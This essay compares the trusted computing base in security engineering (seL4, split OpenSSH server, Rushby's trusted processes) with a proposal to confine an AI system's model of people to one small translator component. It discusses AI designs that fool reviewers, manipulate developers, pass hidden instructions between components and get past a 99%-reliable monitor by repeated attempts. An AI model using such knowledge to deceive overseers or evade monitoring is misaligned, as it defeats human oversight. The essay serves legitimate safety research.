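# Minimizing the trusted computing base as an analogy for isolating human modeling in AI

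## The trusted computing base and why engineers keep it small

The trusted computing base of a computer system is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the system's security policy. Since the early 1970s security engineers have tried to keep it small, because people can thoroughly check only a small one. The same idea applies, at least in principle, to an AI system's human model, which is any representation inside the system that helps it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Engineers would confine the human model to one small, weak component, the translator, which turns people's requests into tasks and reports the results to them. A far more powerful component, the solver, would work on the tasks and by design have no human model. Engineers could then audit the translator closely, while the solver would lack the knowledge it needs to manipulate anyone. How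 far the analogy holds depends on why small trusted bases work in ordinary computers and how well they have worked.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a component is "trusted" if the system relies on it, so that its failure does harm. A trusted component is "trustworthy" only if it deserves that reliance. An untrusted component can misbehave in any way without breaking the stated security policy, so engineers want as much of a system as possible to be untrusted.

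Which components belong to the trusted base depends on the stated policy. Suppose the policy is only that no user may read another user's files. A text editor that garbles its own user's letters is then outside the trusted base, because garbling them doesn't break the rule. If the policy also requires that documents stay intact, the same editor becomes part of the trusted base without any change to its code.

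The kernel, the program that controls what all other programs may do, is at the centre of the trusted base. The processor runs it in a special mode with access to all memory and devices, so every line of it belongs to the base. It ought to be small, though the kernels of mainstream systems have grown very large. Other programs rely on privileges, which are permissions the system can grant or withhold, such as permission to open a certain file. Engineers can check that a component is correct only against a specification, an exact statement of what the component must or must not do.

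### Three demands from 1972

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for doing this when one of the users is hostile and can write programs. By then, teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Fixing the holes they found would not show that a system was secure. The panel argued that even if a team had failed to break in, this would have shown only that the state of the system was unknown.

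The panel built its plan on the reference monitor, the idea that a mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson made three demands on the mechanism:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, those programs are themselves part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two demands.
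- It must be tamper-proof, since a hostile program that could alter the check could switch it off.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a crude reference monitor. But programs needed GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with the confinement switched off. Counting all of GCOS as part of the checking mechanism would meet the first requirement, but GCOS had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the third. Exempting code from the mechanism's checks adds to the code that people have to verify.

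*A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) explains the scheme by comparing it to an office. Clerks work in separate rooms, one for each level of secrecy, and fetch folders from vaults across a hallway. A guard escorts them and stops anyone from reading from a vault above their own level or depositing papers in one below it. However good the guard is, the scheme fails if the rooms have connecting doors. On Rushby's reading, only the demand for smallness and correctness is about the guard, and the other two demands are about the building. So a trusted base has to contain whatever keeps the components apart, as well as whatever checks their requests.

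The office also shows how information can leak while everyone follows the rules. A filing clerk works in the unclassified vault, which holds 26 folders of different sizes. A clerk from the secret room, who may read unclassified papers, asks for the 5th smallest folder, then the 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st. By matching each number to a letter of the alphabet, the filing clerk can write down ENIGMA. This is a covert channel, a path that leaks information although it wasn't designed for communication.

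### What size costs

If code has one flaw per 1,000 lines, a kernel of 10,000 lines has about 10 flaws and a kernel of 30 million lines has about 30,000. That rate is on the low side. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites published estimates that range from 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines in the best case to an average of 6. Many flaws are useless to an attacker, but the ratio of 3,000 to 1 holds as long as the rate is about the same in both kernels.

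Review widens the gap. Suppose reviewers catch each flaw with a probability of 99%, independently of the others (a generous assumption). The chance that they catch all *n* flaws is 0.99ⁿ. For the small kernel, with 10 flaws, that is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For the large one, with 30,000, it is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10¹³¹. Some 300 flaws will probably remain, and an attacker needs only one. Reviewing the large kernel with the same care also takes about 3,000 times as much work.

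Having fewer flaws is only part of the argument for a small kernel. A kernel with ten flaws is insecure, and a 90% chance of having found them all gives an air force little assurance. Small size may also make it possible to prove that no flaws of a given kind remain.

### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel: its designers kept only the most basic functions in the kernel and moved file systems, device drivers and network code out into ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first full proof that the code of a general-purpose kernel follows its specification. They wrote an abstract specification of every operation, then a detailed executable version, then the C code. They proved that each layer refines the one above it, which means that whatever the lower layer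 can do, the upper one already allows. Their mathematical model of the programs running on top of the kernel permits those programs to do anything, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too. In effect they turned the definition of an untrusted component into an assumption of the theorem.

The proof of the seL4 kernel is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. About 9 of those went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof software could contain errors, so it can export its proofs to a proof checker, a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. Nobody then has to trust the 200,000 lines, because the checker will reject the proof if they contain a mistake.

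Verification exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. The total comes to about 18 defects per 1,000 lines. The code was young, but programmers had written it from an already verified design. Many of the defects were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

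In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the management of the processor's caches were correct, and they left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, therefore counts 7,500 lines as verified. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof for some types of processor now extends to the binary code, so the compiler no longer needs to be trusted for those processors.

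A deeper limit is that the proof shows only that the code matches the specification, which may not describe what users want. Klein and colleagues conceded this but replied that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about. That is a fair answer for a kernel, whose guarantees concern matters such as which program may access which memory.

Proofs also make code harder to change. One new feature altered less than 5% of seL4's code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. Verification effort also grows faster than the code, and microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on the blog of the seL4 designer Gernot Heiser, puts the growth at the square of the code's size. A kernel of 30 million lines is about 3,400 times as long as seL4, so at that rate seL4's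 11 person-years would become something like 130 million. This figure extrapolates too far beyond the data to be taken literally, and it assumes that people write the proofs by hand. But even if proofs took less work, the effort would still grow faster than the code, so small code would keep its advantage.

### Splitting a login server

Engineers can also shrink the trusted part of a program when they don't plan to prove the program correct. The best-known case is OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a remote computer. Its server needs the highest privileges on the machine because it must check passwords and open sessions for any user. In early versions, an attacker who exploited a bug anywhere in the server could gain those privileges. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) describes how Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the server in two.

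When a connection arrives, a privileged process starts a second process and removes its privileges. The second process runs under an otherwise unused identity and can access only an empty directory instead of the file system. It handles all the traffic from the network, which is where attacks come from. When it needs to check a user name or password, or sign a value with the server's secret key, it must send a request to the privileged process. The privileged process accepts only a short list of requests, which changes with the stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other. When it signs a value, it returns only the signature, so the second process never receives the key.

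After the split, about 17,600 lines of code ran without privilege and 8,400 ran with it, counting outside libraries. The change touched 2% of the existing code, added about 3,000 lines and did not measurably slow logins. Provos and colleagues examined five serious flaws in earlier versions and found that the split would have stopped attackers from gaining full control through any of them. One of the five was in a third-party compression library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code could not have caught it.

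A third of the code still ran with full powers, and a flaw turned up there in 2024. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* describes how it let an attacker take over a Linux machine without logging in, the first such flaw in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. Unit 42, a security research team, traced it to privileged code that the server ran without any confinement. The long period without such a flaw is some evidence that the split works, though careful programming may also have helped, and the flaw appeared where the theory predicts a flaw does the most harm. The developers have kept reducing the trusted code. OpenSSH's *release 10.0*, from April 2025, moved the code that handles logins into a separate program with its own memory.

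### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would stop

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit for a whole operating system. They took all 115 Linux flaws that the public vulnerability database rated critical as of late 2017, and considered what each would have done in a hypothetical system with all the functions of Linux, built on seL4. They judged this by the effect on a hypothetical bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. Two authors judged each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. They could classify 112 of the flaws.

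| Effect on the application in the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None: the flaw is harmless to it | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided that the kernel has a proof | 12 | 11% |
| Loses a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as before | 5 | 4% |

96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. One of these was in a driver for wireless devices. Linux runs that driver inside the kernel, so a malformed packet could give an attacker control of the whole machine. As a separate program, the driver could do little except operate the wireless hardware. Five flaws would have remained critical, including one in a touchscreen driver that could let an attacker overwrite the software that starts the phone, which runs before any kernel does.

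The study analyzed a system that nobody had built. It assumed that the application took every precaution, such as encrypting its files, and Heiser is a co-author of both the study and seL4. The estimated statistical uncertainty was about nine percentage points. Even so, the split between the rows is informative. Isolation accounted for most of the improvement, and the proof accounted for 12 flaws. Moving a service out of the kernel protects applications that do not use that service, but in the largest group, 43 flaws, an attacker could still get at the application's data through a service it depended on.

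### Rushby's trusted processes

Well before these cases, Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, had objected that the powers engineers take out of the kernel tend to reappear in software that runs alongside it. Military kernels of the time enforced a single system-wide rule that information may flow up to a higher classification but never down. A program running at a high level therefore may not write to a lower-level file, or even delete it.

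A print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printer, has to read documents of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. The queued files keep their owners' levels so that the owners can check on their jobs. The spooler should delete an unclassified file after printing it, but the rule forbids that. The usual solution was to declare the spooler a "trusted process", exempt from the rule. Backup programs and parts of the network software also needed exemptions.

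Each exemption enlarged the trusted base, which Rushby defined as the kernel plus all the trusted processes. Worse, nobody knew what to prove about the combination. The formal models specified the rules the kernel must enforce but contained no test for when a program could safely ignore them.

The ACCAT Guard is a real example of this. It passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to approve each message going down. Its builders chose a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so all the downward traffic, which was the dangerous part, went through processes exempt from that rule. Verifying those processes "consumed far more resources than originally planned", according to a survey that Rushby quotes.

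Rushby thought the fault lay in imposing one uniform rule on components with different jobs, not in keeping the trusted base small. He proposed putting each trusted function in an isolated component with its own requirements, and limiting the kernel to keeping the components apart. In his design for an encryption device, the only software that had to be trusted was a censor, a simple program that checks everything passing between two components against fixed rules.

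The objection still applies to modern designs. seL4 leaves decisions about memory allocation to a program outside the kernel. Klein and colleagues grant that this program remains in the trusted base, but the separation lets engineers verify it separately from the kernel. The objection also applies to the AI proposal. If a rule bars every component from having a human model, the translator is a trusted process in Rushby's sense, exempt because it can't do its job under the rule. A proof about the rest of the system would not cover what the translator does with its exemption.

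### The argument in 2026

AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers. In its notes for version 10.6, OpenSSH (2026) said it had received a flood of security reports, many of them from AI models. Many describe bugs with no realistic security impact. But the developers had repeatedly seen one person find a flaw with AI and a second researcher then find it independently, so they concluded that attackers could find the same flaws. They now publish fixes more often instead of holding them for the next planned release.

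A harder case came a month later. Arghire's *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass* (2026) reported that certain accounts on some Linux systems accepted any password between 257 and 1,024 characters long. The developers learned of the problem on November 4 and released a workaround the next day. They hurried because AI agents had recently rediscovered other bugs within hours, according to an announcement reproduced in Hansteen's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (2026). By November 9, botnets and cryptocurrency miners were using the flaw, according to Arghire's *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (2026).

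Defenders can use AI to clean up large trusted bases, which arguably weakens the case for small ones. In the earlier estimate, if review with AI catches 99.99% of flaws instead of 99%, the kernel of 30 million lines goes from some 300 remaining flaws to about 3. But its chance of having none is still only about 5%, against 99.9% for the small kernel. Rediscovery can also help defenders. If everyone's tools find the same flaws, a defender who searches first removes exactly those that attackers would have found. That helps only where users install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw, and they had only a few days to do so for the November flaw.

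On balance, the argument for small trusted bases looks stronger than it did. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an undated blog post, quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi as saying that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary trusted code becomes a liability 10 to 100 times as large. The multiplier is a guess, but the direction seems right. Developers are also acting on this argument. OpenSSH's *release 10.5*, from August 2026, reduced the code a stranger can reach before logging in, at the suggestion of a researcher at Anthropic.

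The same blog post adds that making the trusted component small is the easy half of the work. Users also need evidence that the component is correct and is the one actually running. The November flaw supports this point. The developers believed its root cause lay outside OpenSSH, in software that OpenSSH relied on and that was therefore part of its trusted base. Splitting the server could not contain the flaw because the privileged side checks the password itself, and that check, though a small task, gave the wrong answer.

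## The proposal to confine knowledge of people to one small component

Treating an AI system's human model like a trusted computing base makes sense only if knowledge of people does harm when something goes wrong. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives two main reasons to think it does: people can no longer check the system's work independently, and the system's bugs become more dangerous.

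### A transit system for a new city

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that developers have built a very capable AI system and want it to design the mass transit network of a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, so they run it in isolation, first on data about an invented city and then on data about stranger ones. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking network, along with metrics and arguments for it. The developers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

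Whether a design that looks good is good depends partly on whether the AI system that produced it has a model of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as reading a report and approving it. Developers have only these procedures for evaluating the system's work. If a system designing a transit network knows a lot about transit and nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it can also predict the reviewers, it could produce a bad design whose flaws they will miss.

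Suppose, for illustration, that half of the system's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they approve only 10% of the bad designs, so the probability that an approved design is good is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system can predict which flaws the reviewers overlook, and its bad designs mostly have flaws of that kind, the reviewers approve 90% of the bad designs too. The probability then falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.45), or 50%, which is the same as before the review, so approval gives the developers no information about whether a design is good.

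Kumar and Garrabrant express this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgment of the people who audit them. But the measure should exclude the information that a good design and a competent reviewer share because both depend on facts about transit. They would share this even if the system had never encountered a human. Only the information beyond that, such as which pages of a report reviewers skip, undermines the audit.

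Taking the human model out of a system doesn't completely solve the problem. If developers reject a strange design, debug the system and try again, they select for versions they will approve, whether or not those versions are good. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than when the system models its reviewers, which seems right. Developers might go through 20 versions, while a system with such a model could test millions of drafts on it before showing anyone a design.

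A system's knowledge of its reviewers can spoil an audit only if something also pushes the system towards designs they approve, as training on human approval does. An honest consultant, for example, knows what a client will overlook and doesn't exploit it. In principle, developers could remove the push towards approval and leave the knowledge. The argument for removing the knowledge is that developers can't yet verify a system's motives. Security engineers reason the same way about untrusted programs.

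### Bugs that depend on knowledge of people

Developers rarely build exactly what they designed. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe, because a mistake will probably produce one of these nearby systems. They expect a system's behavior to depend on what it knows, and they expect a bug to change how the system uses that knowledge. So the less a system knows about what people care about, the less likely a bug is to make it use that knowledge to harm them.

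A bug could reverse the sign of a system's objective, so that the system minimises what it should maximise. A system whose objective is a score on abstract puzzles would then become bad at puzzles, but one whose objective is a detailed model of what passengers want would look for the transit network they would hate most. Other bugs might lead a system to hide its activity or manipulate its developers, and a good psychological model makes both much easier. Poor security is also dangerous because, if a system accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, outsiders can extort concessions by threatening those things.

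This argument concerns the worst outcomes, and it doesn't show that ignorance of people makes a system safer on average. A system that designs a station without knowing how crowds behave in a fire may make the exits too narrow. But reviewers have a fair chance of catching such a mistake, because no process has selected for mistakes that escape them.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative concerns. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Because people have goals, a system built to predict them might also develop parts with their own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling adds only a little to this risk.

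### Four policies

Researchers who take these dangers seriously disagree about what to do. Developers could do without human models, limit them, confine them to one component, or accept them and rely on oversight.

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more people to work on AI systems that do without human models, though they said their arguments weren't decisive. Someone would still have to turn a useful task into one that makes no reference to people, and they would leave that to humans alone or to systems that don't model humans. In the transit case, planners would write out the numbers of trips, the costs and the constraints by hand, and the system would receive only a mathematical problem. They acknowledged that this is hard. People leave things they care about out of explicit specifications, and a transit task reveals something about passengers however abstractly the planners state it. In 2021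 Garrabrant put a small but non-negligible probability on the idea that systems without human models could be enough to get the world through the dangers of advanced AI.

In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, proposed an AI that doesn't model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind. Such an AI could understand materials and machines extremely well. If it designed a transit system, it might use the rule that most passengers will walk 500 metres to a stop, but it could not simulate a planner reading its report. The limit also covers the AI's own mind and those of distant superintelligences that might try to influence it.

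Arbital outlines two ways to confine an AI's modeling of people. Developers could design an AI that detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. They would need a reliable way to recognise every such case, including cases where the AI is modeling something that people merely affect, which are common in a transit network. Alternatively, they could use an AI that has known algorithms and doesn't improve itself, and have human monitors approve each new subject before the AI starts to model it. That might work if the AI takes up a new subject every week, but not if it tries to open a new area of human modeling every second.

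Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital article that people would hardly accept "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the cap would make the problem much easier. If an AI is safe only until it starts to think about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. Developers would certainly want to fix such an AI, but a security engineer would reply that every large system has flaws, and that limiting the damage is worthwhile even when nobody knows what they are.

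Confining human models to a translator has a close precedent in security engineering. In *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*, Lie (2005) proposed taking the security-critical part out of an application and running it in a separate virtual machine, on an operating system with only the functions that part needs. He estimated that this would shrink the trusted base about 100-fold, from millions of lines of code to tens of thousands. The translator would be the AI equivalent of the security-critical part.

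No author appears to have stated this analogy outright. It combines Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns with the security engineers' solution, and none of them has endorsed the combination. Kumar and Garrabrant's rule about who may write the task excludes the combination, because the translator is a system that models humans.

The nearest published idea takes the opposite approach to the translator proposal, under which people have to trust the human model. *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, an essay by a researcher in formal verification, compares people to a complex legacy system, the worst kind of thing to have in a specification that must be right. If a specification has *N* separate concerns, a proof may have to deal with every pair of them, or about *N*² cases. The researcher would therefore try to write a top-level specification that doesn't mention humans. AI systems could still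 build sophisticated models of people, but those models would stay outside the trusted base.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would accept human models and work on overseeing the systems that have them. He argues that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviors a system has to choose between, so 20 bits are enough to pick one transit network out of about a million. The most useful systems will have the most bits, and will therefore understand people well. On this view, giving up human models makes a system less useful, and competitors will not give them up unless there is strong global coordination or one developer is far ahead. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, likewise preferred methods that work even if the AI has a good model of humans.

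In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah acknowledged that oversight has its own drawback, because a system picks up more information about people when they give it feedback on its reasoning and not just on its results. He still thought oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. But he agreed that it was worth steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, where success depends on modeling customers.

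### Very well or not at all

Kumar and Garrabrant object to any middle course. They write that to the extent that human modeling is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. They conclude that developers should probably make a single yes-or-no choice early. They don't explain why a middle course is bad, but their other arguments suggest a reason. A mediocre human model may be good enough to find the flaws that reviewers overlook, yet too poor to capture what people really want.

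This objection is strong against a cap, because an approved class of models gives the whole system a moderate amount of knowledge about people, which may be exactly the wrong amount. It is weaker against the translator proposal, because developers can decide separately for each component and give a human model to the translator but not the solver. The solver does nearly all of the searching among possible designs, and without a human model it can't search for designs that fool the reviewers, at least as long as developers don't train the two components together on the reviewers' approval.

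The reviewers' judgment is independent of the solver but not of the translator, which writes the report they read. To keep the audit independent, they would have to examine the network itself, or measurements of it that the translator can't alter, such as travel times from a separate simulation. Kumar and Garrabrant's demand that a system model people very well if it models them at all also still applies to the translator, which the proposal requires to be small and weak. The translator can meet both requirements only if its job is narrow enough for a weak system to do well, for example if it asks the planners what they meant instead of guessing.

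### What corresponds to what

Unmitigated Risk traces the rules for this kind of design to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Two of their principles apply directly here, though the individual parts correspond less closely. Least privilege means that each program gets only the permissions it needs, so the solver should get only the knowledge it needs to design a network. Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check, so nothing should pass between the solver and people unchecked.

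| Ordinary computer | AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel: controls what other programs may do | The translator or a simple checker, depending on the design | A kernel doesn't need to understand the letters or pictures in the files it protects |
| Privilege: permission to read a file, for example | Human model: the ability to predict people | Training produces the ability, and nobody hands it out |
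| Untrusted program | The solver, and in some designs the translator | The solver may learn things its developers never gave it |
| Interface: a fixed list of requests | The format for tasks and results | A plan for a city holds far more information than a request to open a file |
| Attacker: someone who exploits a flaw or writes a hostile program | A component whose training gave it aims that nobody intended | The attacker may be the trusted component itself |
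| Security policy: who may read or change which data | No component manipulates people | Nobody has an exact definition of manipulation |

Two of the mismatches affect the whole comparison, and one is the reason people rely on the trusted component. Checking a kernel justifies relying on it, but people would have to rely on the translator even if nobody had managed to check it, because it holds the dangerous capacity. A small translator that nobody can analyse has only part of the advantage that small size gave seL4.

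The other mismatch is that an operating system restricts permissions, while the proposal would restrict abilities. An operating system records each privilege it grants and can revoke it by deleting the record. The unprivileged OpenSSH process can't read a secret key that it never receives, however clever its code is. A neural network has no comparable record of its abilities. It acquires them to varying degrees in training, and its developers may not know that it has them. A solver might also infer facts about people from the tasks it receives, so developers who don't give it a human model can't be sure that it hasn't built one.

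How serious these mismatches are depends on which component is treated as the kernel, and there are three ways to assign that role. Suppose in each case that the city's planners ask for a network that gets people to work quickly without cutting off the old quarter. The translator turns this into a problem about 400 numbered zones, with the trips per hour between each pair, a budget, and a minimum level of service for the zones in the old quarter. The solver returns routes and timetables, and the translator explains them to the planners.

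### The translator as the kernel

On the simplest reading, the translator is the kernel, because everything that passes between the solver and the planners goes through it. The planners must then trust it for almost everything. It has to understand their request, state the task correctly, notice anything harmful in the solver's design and report the design honestly.

The proposal is difficult to carry out if the translator must meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor: it must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse completely. The translator will always be invoked if it is the only path between the solver and people. Making it tamper-proof is harder. The solver can't rewrite the translator's code, but the solver's output becomes the translator's input, and instructions hidden in an input can change what a language model does. If the translator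 is a modern language model, it is also too large and opaque for anyone to analyse completely.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses these demands to argue against the common practice of giving a model a list of rules and telling it to enforce them. The paper argues that this practice is almost certain to fail because it makes an untrusted component its own reference monitor. The translator would be in much the same position, since it would have to police its own use of its knowledge of people.

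Some security researchers already include the language model in the trusted base of an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser). *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines that base as every component whose compromise undermines security, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its standing instructions. It also calls the model an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must validate before running. These positions are consistent only if the validation is incomplete. If it caught everything harmful, the model could misbehave without undermining security and would not belong to the trusted base.

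*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) identifies the partly random behavior of language models as another problem with building a trusted base from them. Its example is a monitor that refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and one who tries 500 times has a chance of more than 99%. By contrast, engineers can fix a kernel bug that causes the same failure every time. In the transit case, the solver might submit thousands of drafts, so a translator that catches 99% of harmful ones would not be good enough.

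### The translator as a privileged process

The translator could instead be a privileged process beside an unprivileged solver, as in the split OpenSSH server. An ordinary kernel, perhaps seL4, would keep the two apart and pass messages between them. The planners would still have to trust the translator to state the task correctly, to report honestly and to use its knowledge of people for nothing else. But they wouldn't have to trust it to maintain the separation, because the kernel would do that, and engineers can verify the kernel.

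This reading fits the proposal better. The privileged part of OpenSSH is likewise trusted because of the powers it holds, and nobody has proved it correct. OpenSSH's good but imperfect record is therefore a better guide than seL4's proof to what the translator might achieve.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that some designers of AI agents already keep a small core and move most functions into separate tools. This split improves security only if the tools have less privilege than the core and something mediates their interactions with it. Otherwise it moves complexity without reducing any component's authority. By that standard, a transit solver that can browse the web or write directly to the planners is not really separate, even if it runs on a different machine from the translator.

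The comparison with OpenSSH breaks down because the two designs expose different parts. In OpenSSH, the unprivileged process deals with strangers on the network while the privileged one stays behind it, so an attacker who takes over the exposed process still lacks the key. In the AI proposal, the component that knows about people also talks to them. If this translator goes wrong, it already has the knowledge it needs to manipulate the planners and can communicate with them directly.

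### A simple checker as the kernel

Finally, the kernel could be a simple program that checks the solver's design against a formal specification and rejects any design that violates it. For the transit network, the specification might require that the total cost stay within the budget, that no two trains occupy the same section of track at once, and that passengers can leave any station within six minutes. The planners would have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, the data about the city and the specification, but neither neural network. Recent designs for AI agents in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) and *Containment Verification* (2026) leave the language model out of the trusted base in roughly this way.

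A checker could also help with the problem of independent audits. *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests that people should audit formal specifications instead of giving feedback on how good a plan's consequences appear. Training then no longer optimises the system for human approval, which removes the usual reason for it to produce plans that fool people. In the transit case, this works for the solver, which gains nothing by impressing the planners. But if the translator writes the specification and its training rewards specifications that the planners approve, the translator has that same reason to fool them.

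*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* gives another reason to favor this approach. When one proof covers a whole system from top to bottom, only the specifications at the two ends still have to be trusted. A mistake in a middle layer either makes the proof fail or doesn't affect the final result. The translator's description of the 400 zones would be such a middle layer. If a proof showed that the finished network met the planners' own requirements, nobody would need to trust that description. But the planners would first have to state those requirements exactly, and they wanted a translator because they needed help making phrases like "without cutting off the old quarter" exact.

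The checker shrinks the trusted base partly by narrowing the policy. The translator is untrusted only with respect to the rules in the specification, and none of those rules covers what it tells the planners. If it persuades them that the six-minute rule is too expensive and they delete it, the checker will accept a station that people can't escape from in a fire, because the design will still satisfy every remaining rule.

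## Keeping the solver ignorant of people

Whichever component serves as the kernel, the proposal achieves little unless the solver really lacks a human model. An operating system can keep a secret key from a program, but almost everything people write, build or ask for contains information about them, so a solver that learns from data may infer what its developers withheld.

### How knowledge of people gets in

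A solver would learn about people mainly through text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in documents that people wrote, and good predictions often depend on what the writer believed or wanted. Removing documents about psychology would therefore leave most of the knowledge about people in place. Models can also learn a lot from stray fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program from rules is much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human text and video.

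Even a solver that never reads a sentence receives tasks that reflect the purposes of the people who set them. According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers chose them to resemble practical problems. Suppose developers train a solver on a million scheduling problems, hardly any of which include an activity between midnight and 5 a.m. The solver can infer that the people who set the problems are inactive for part of each day. If the penalty for a missed delivery is always far smaller than the penalty for a collision, the solver also learns something about what those people value.

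A solver can also learn about people from human artifacts in its data. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2021 that these artifacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. For example, a solver that studies software will find that programmers divide long programs into short pieces with descriptive names. A computer needs neither, so they are evidence of how much a programmer can keep in mind at once.

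A solver also learns about people from developers' feedback, and it learns more from feedback on its reasoning than from feedback on its results, as Shah acknowledged in his 2021 discussion with Garrabrant. A program can often grade results, for instance by simulating a design, and such grades may contain very little information about people. But nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgment, so a solver graded on its reasoning also learns the peculiarities of the people who judge it. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add only 1% to a system for sales or marketing, which models customers anyway. He made up the numbers, but if the pattern is right, this feedback causes the largest proportional increase in knowledge of people in solvers that could otherwise have known little about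 them.

Withholding the feedback is also risky. The solver would have to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and the result could be alien and hard for people to follow. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different to compare directly and was unsure which was larger.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano's argument against hiding information about people begins with an AI trained to answer questions. Its trainers want it to report what it believes, but they can reward only answers that look right to them. The AI may then learn to predict what a human judge would say, if that is easier to learn than honesty. An AI that already has a human model can reuse it to make that prediction. Hiding information about people might therefore push the AI back towards honest answers, and an AI with no such information would have no human model to reuse.

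Christiano thought, however, that some leakage was inevitable and that training would favor a policy that used whatever leaked. Even a little knowledge of how people respond to questions helps in predicting the judge, but it may not help in answering honestly. The favored policy might then fall somewhere between honesty and prediction. He allowed that moderate leakage might be harmless, but said it would make him quite uncomfortable.

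He also described a way for the AI to please the judge without leaked facts. It could learn to translate its own picture of the world into the one people have, then answer from that. The questions and approved answers contain enough information to infer the human picture. Hiding everything else wouldn't help, because the AI needs those questions and answers to learn its task.

In the translator proposal, these two problems mainly affect the translator, which has to answer people's questions and is supposed to know about people. If a simulation grades the solver, training doesn't reward it for predicting a judge, and scraps of knowledge about judges don't help it. But if people grade the solver's designs, it faces the same pressure as Christiano's AI.

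Christiano's more general objection, which applies whoever grades the solver, is that hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner is "security through obscurity", a design that is safe only while attackers don't know how it works. Cryptographers also rely on secrets, but they choose keys at random, so an attacker can't infer a key from other information. They can also replace a key that leaks, whereas developers can't replace human psychology once an AI has learned about it. Christiano did sometimes hope to make the training process too complicated for an AI to reason about, by having other learning systems take part in it. He considered this closer to a secret key, because developers could add complexity as the AI improved.

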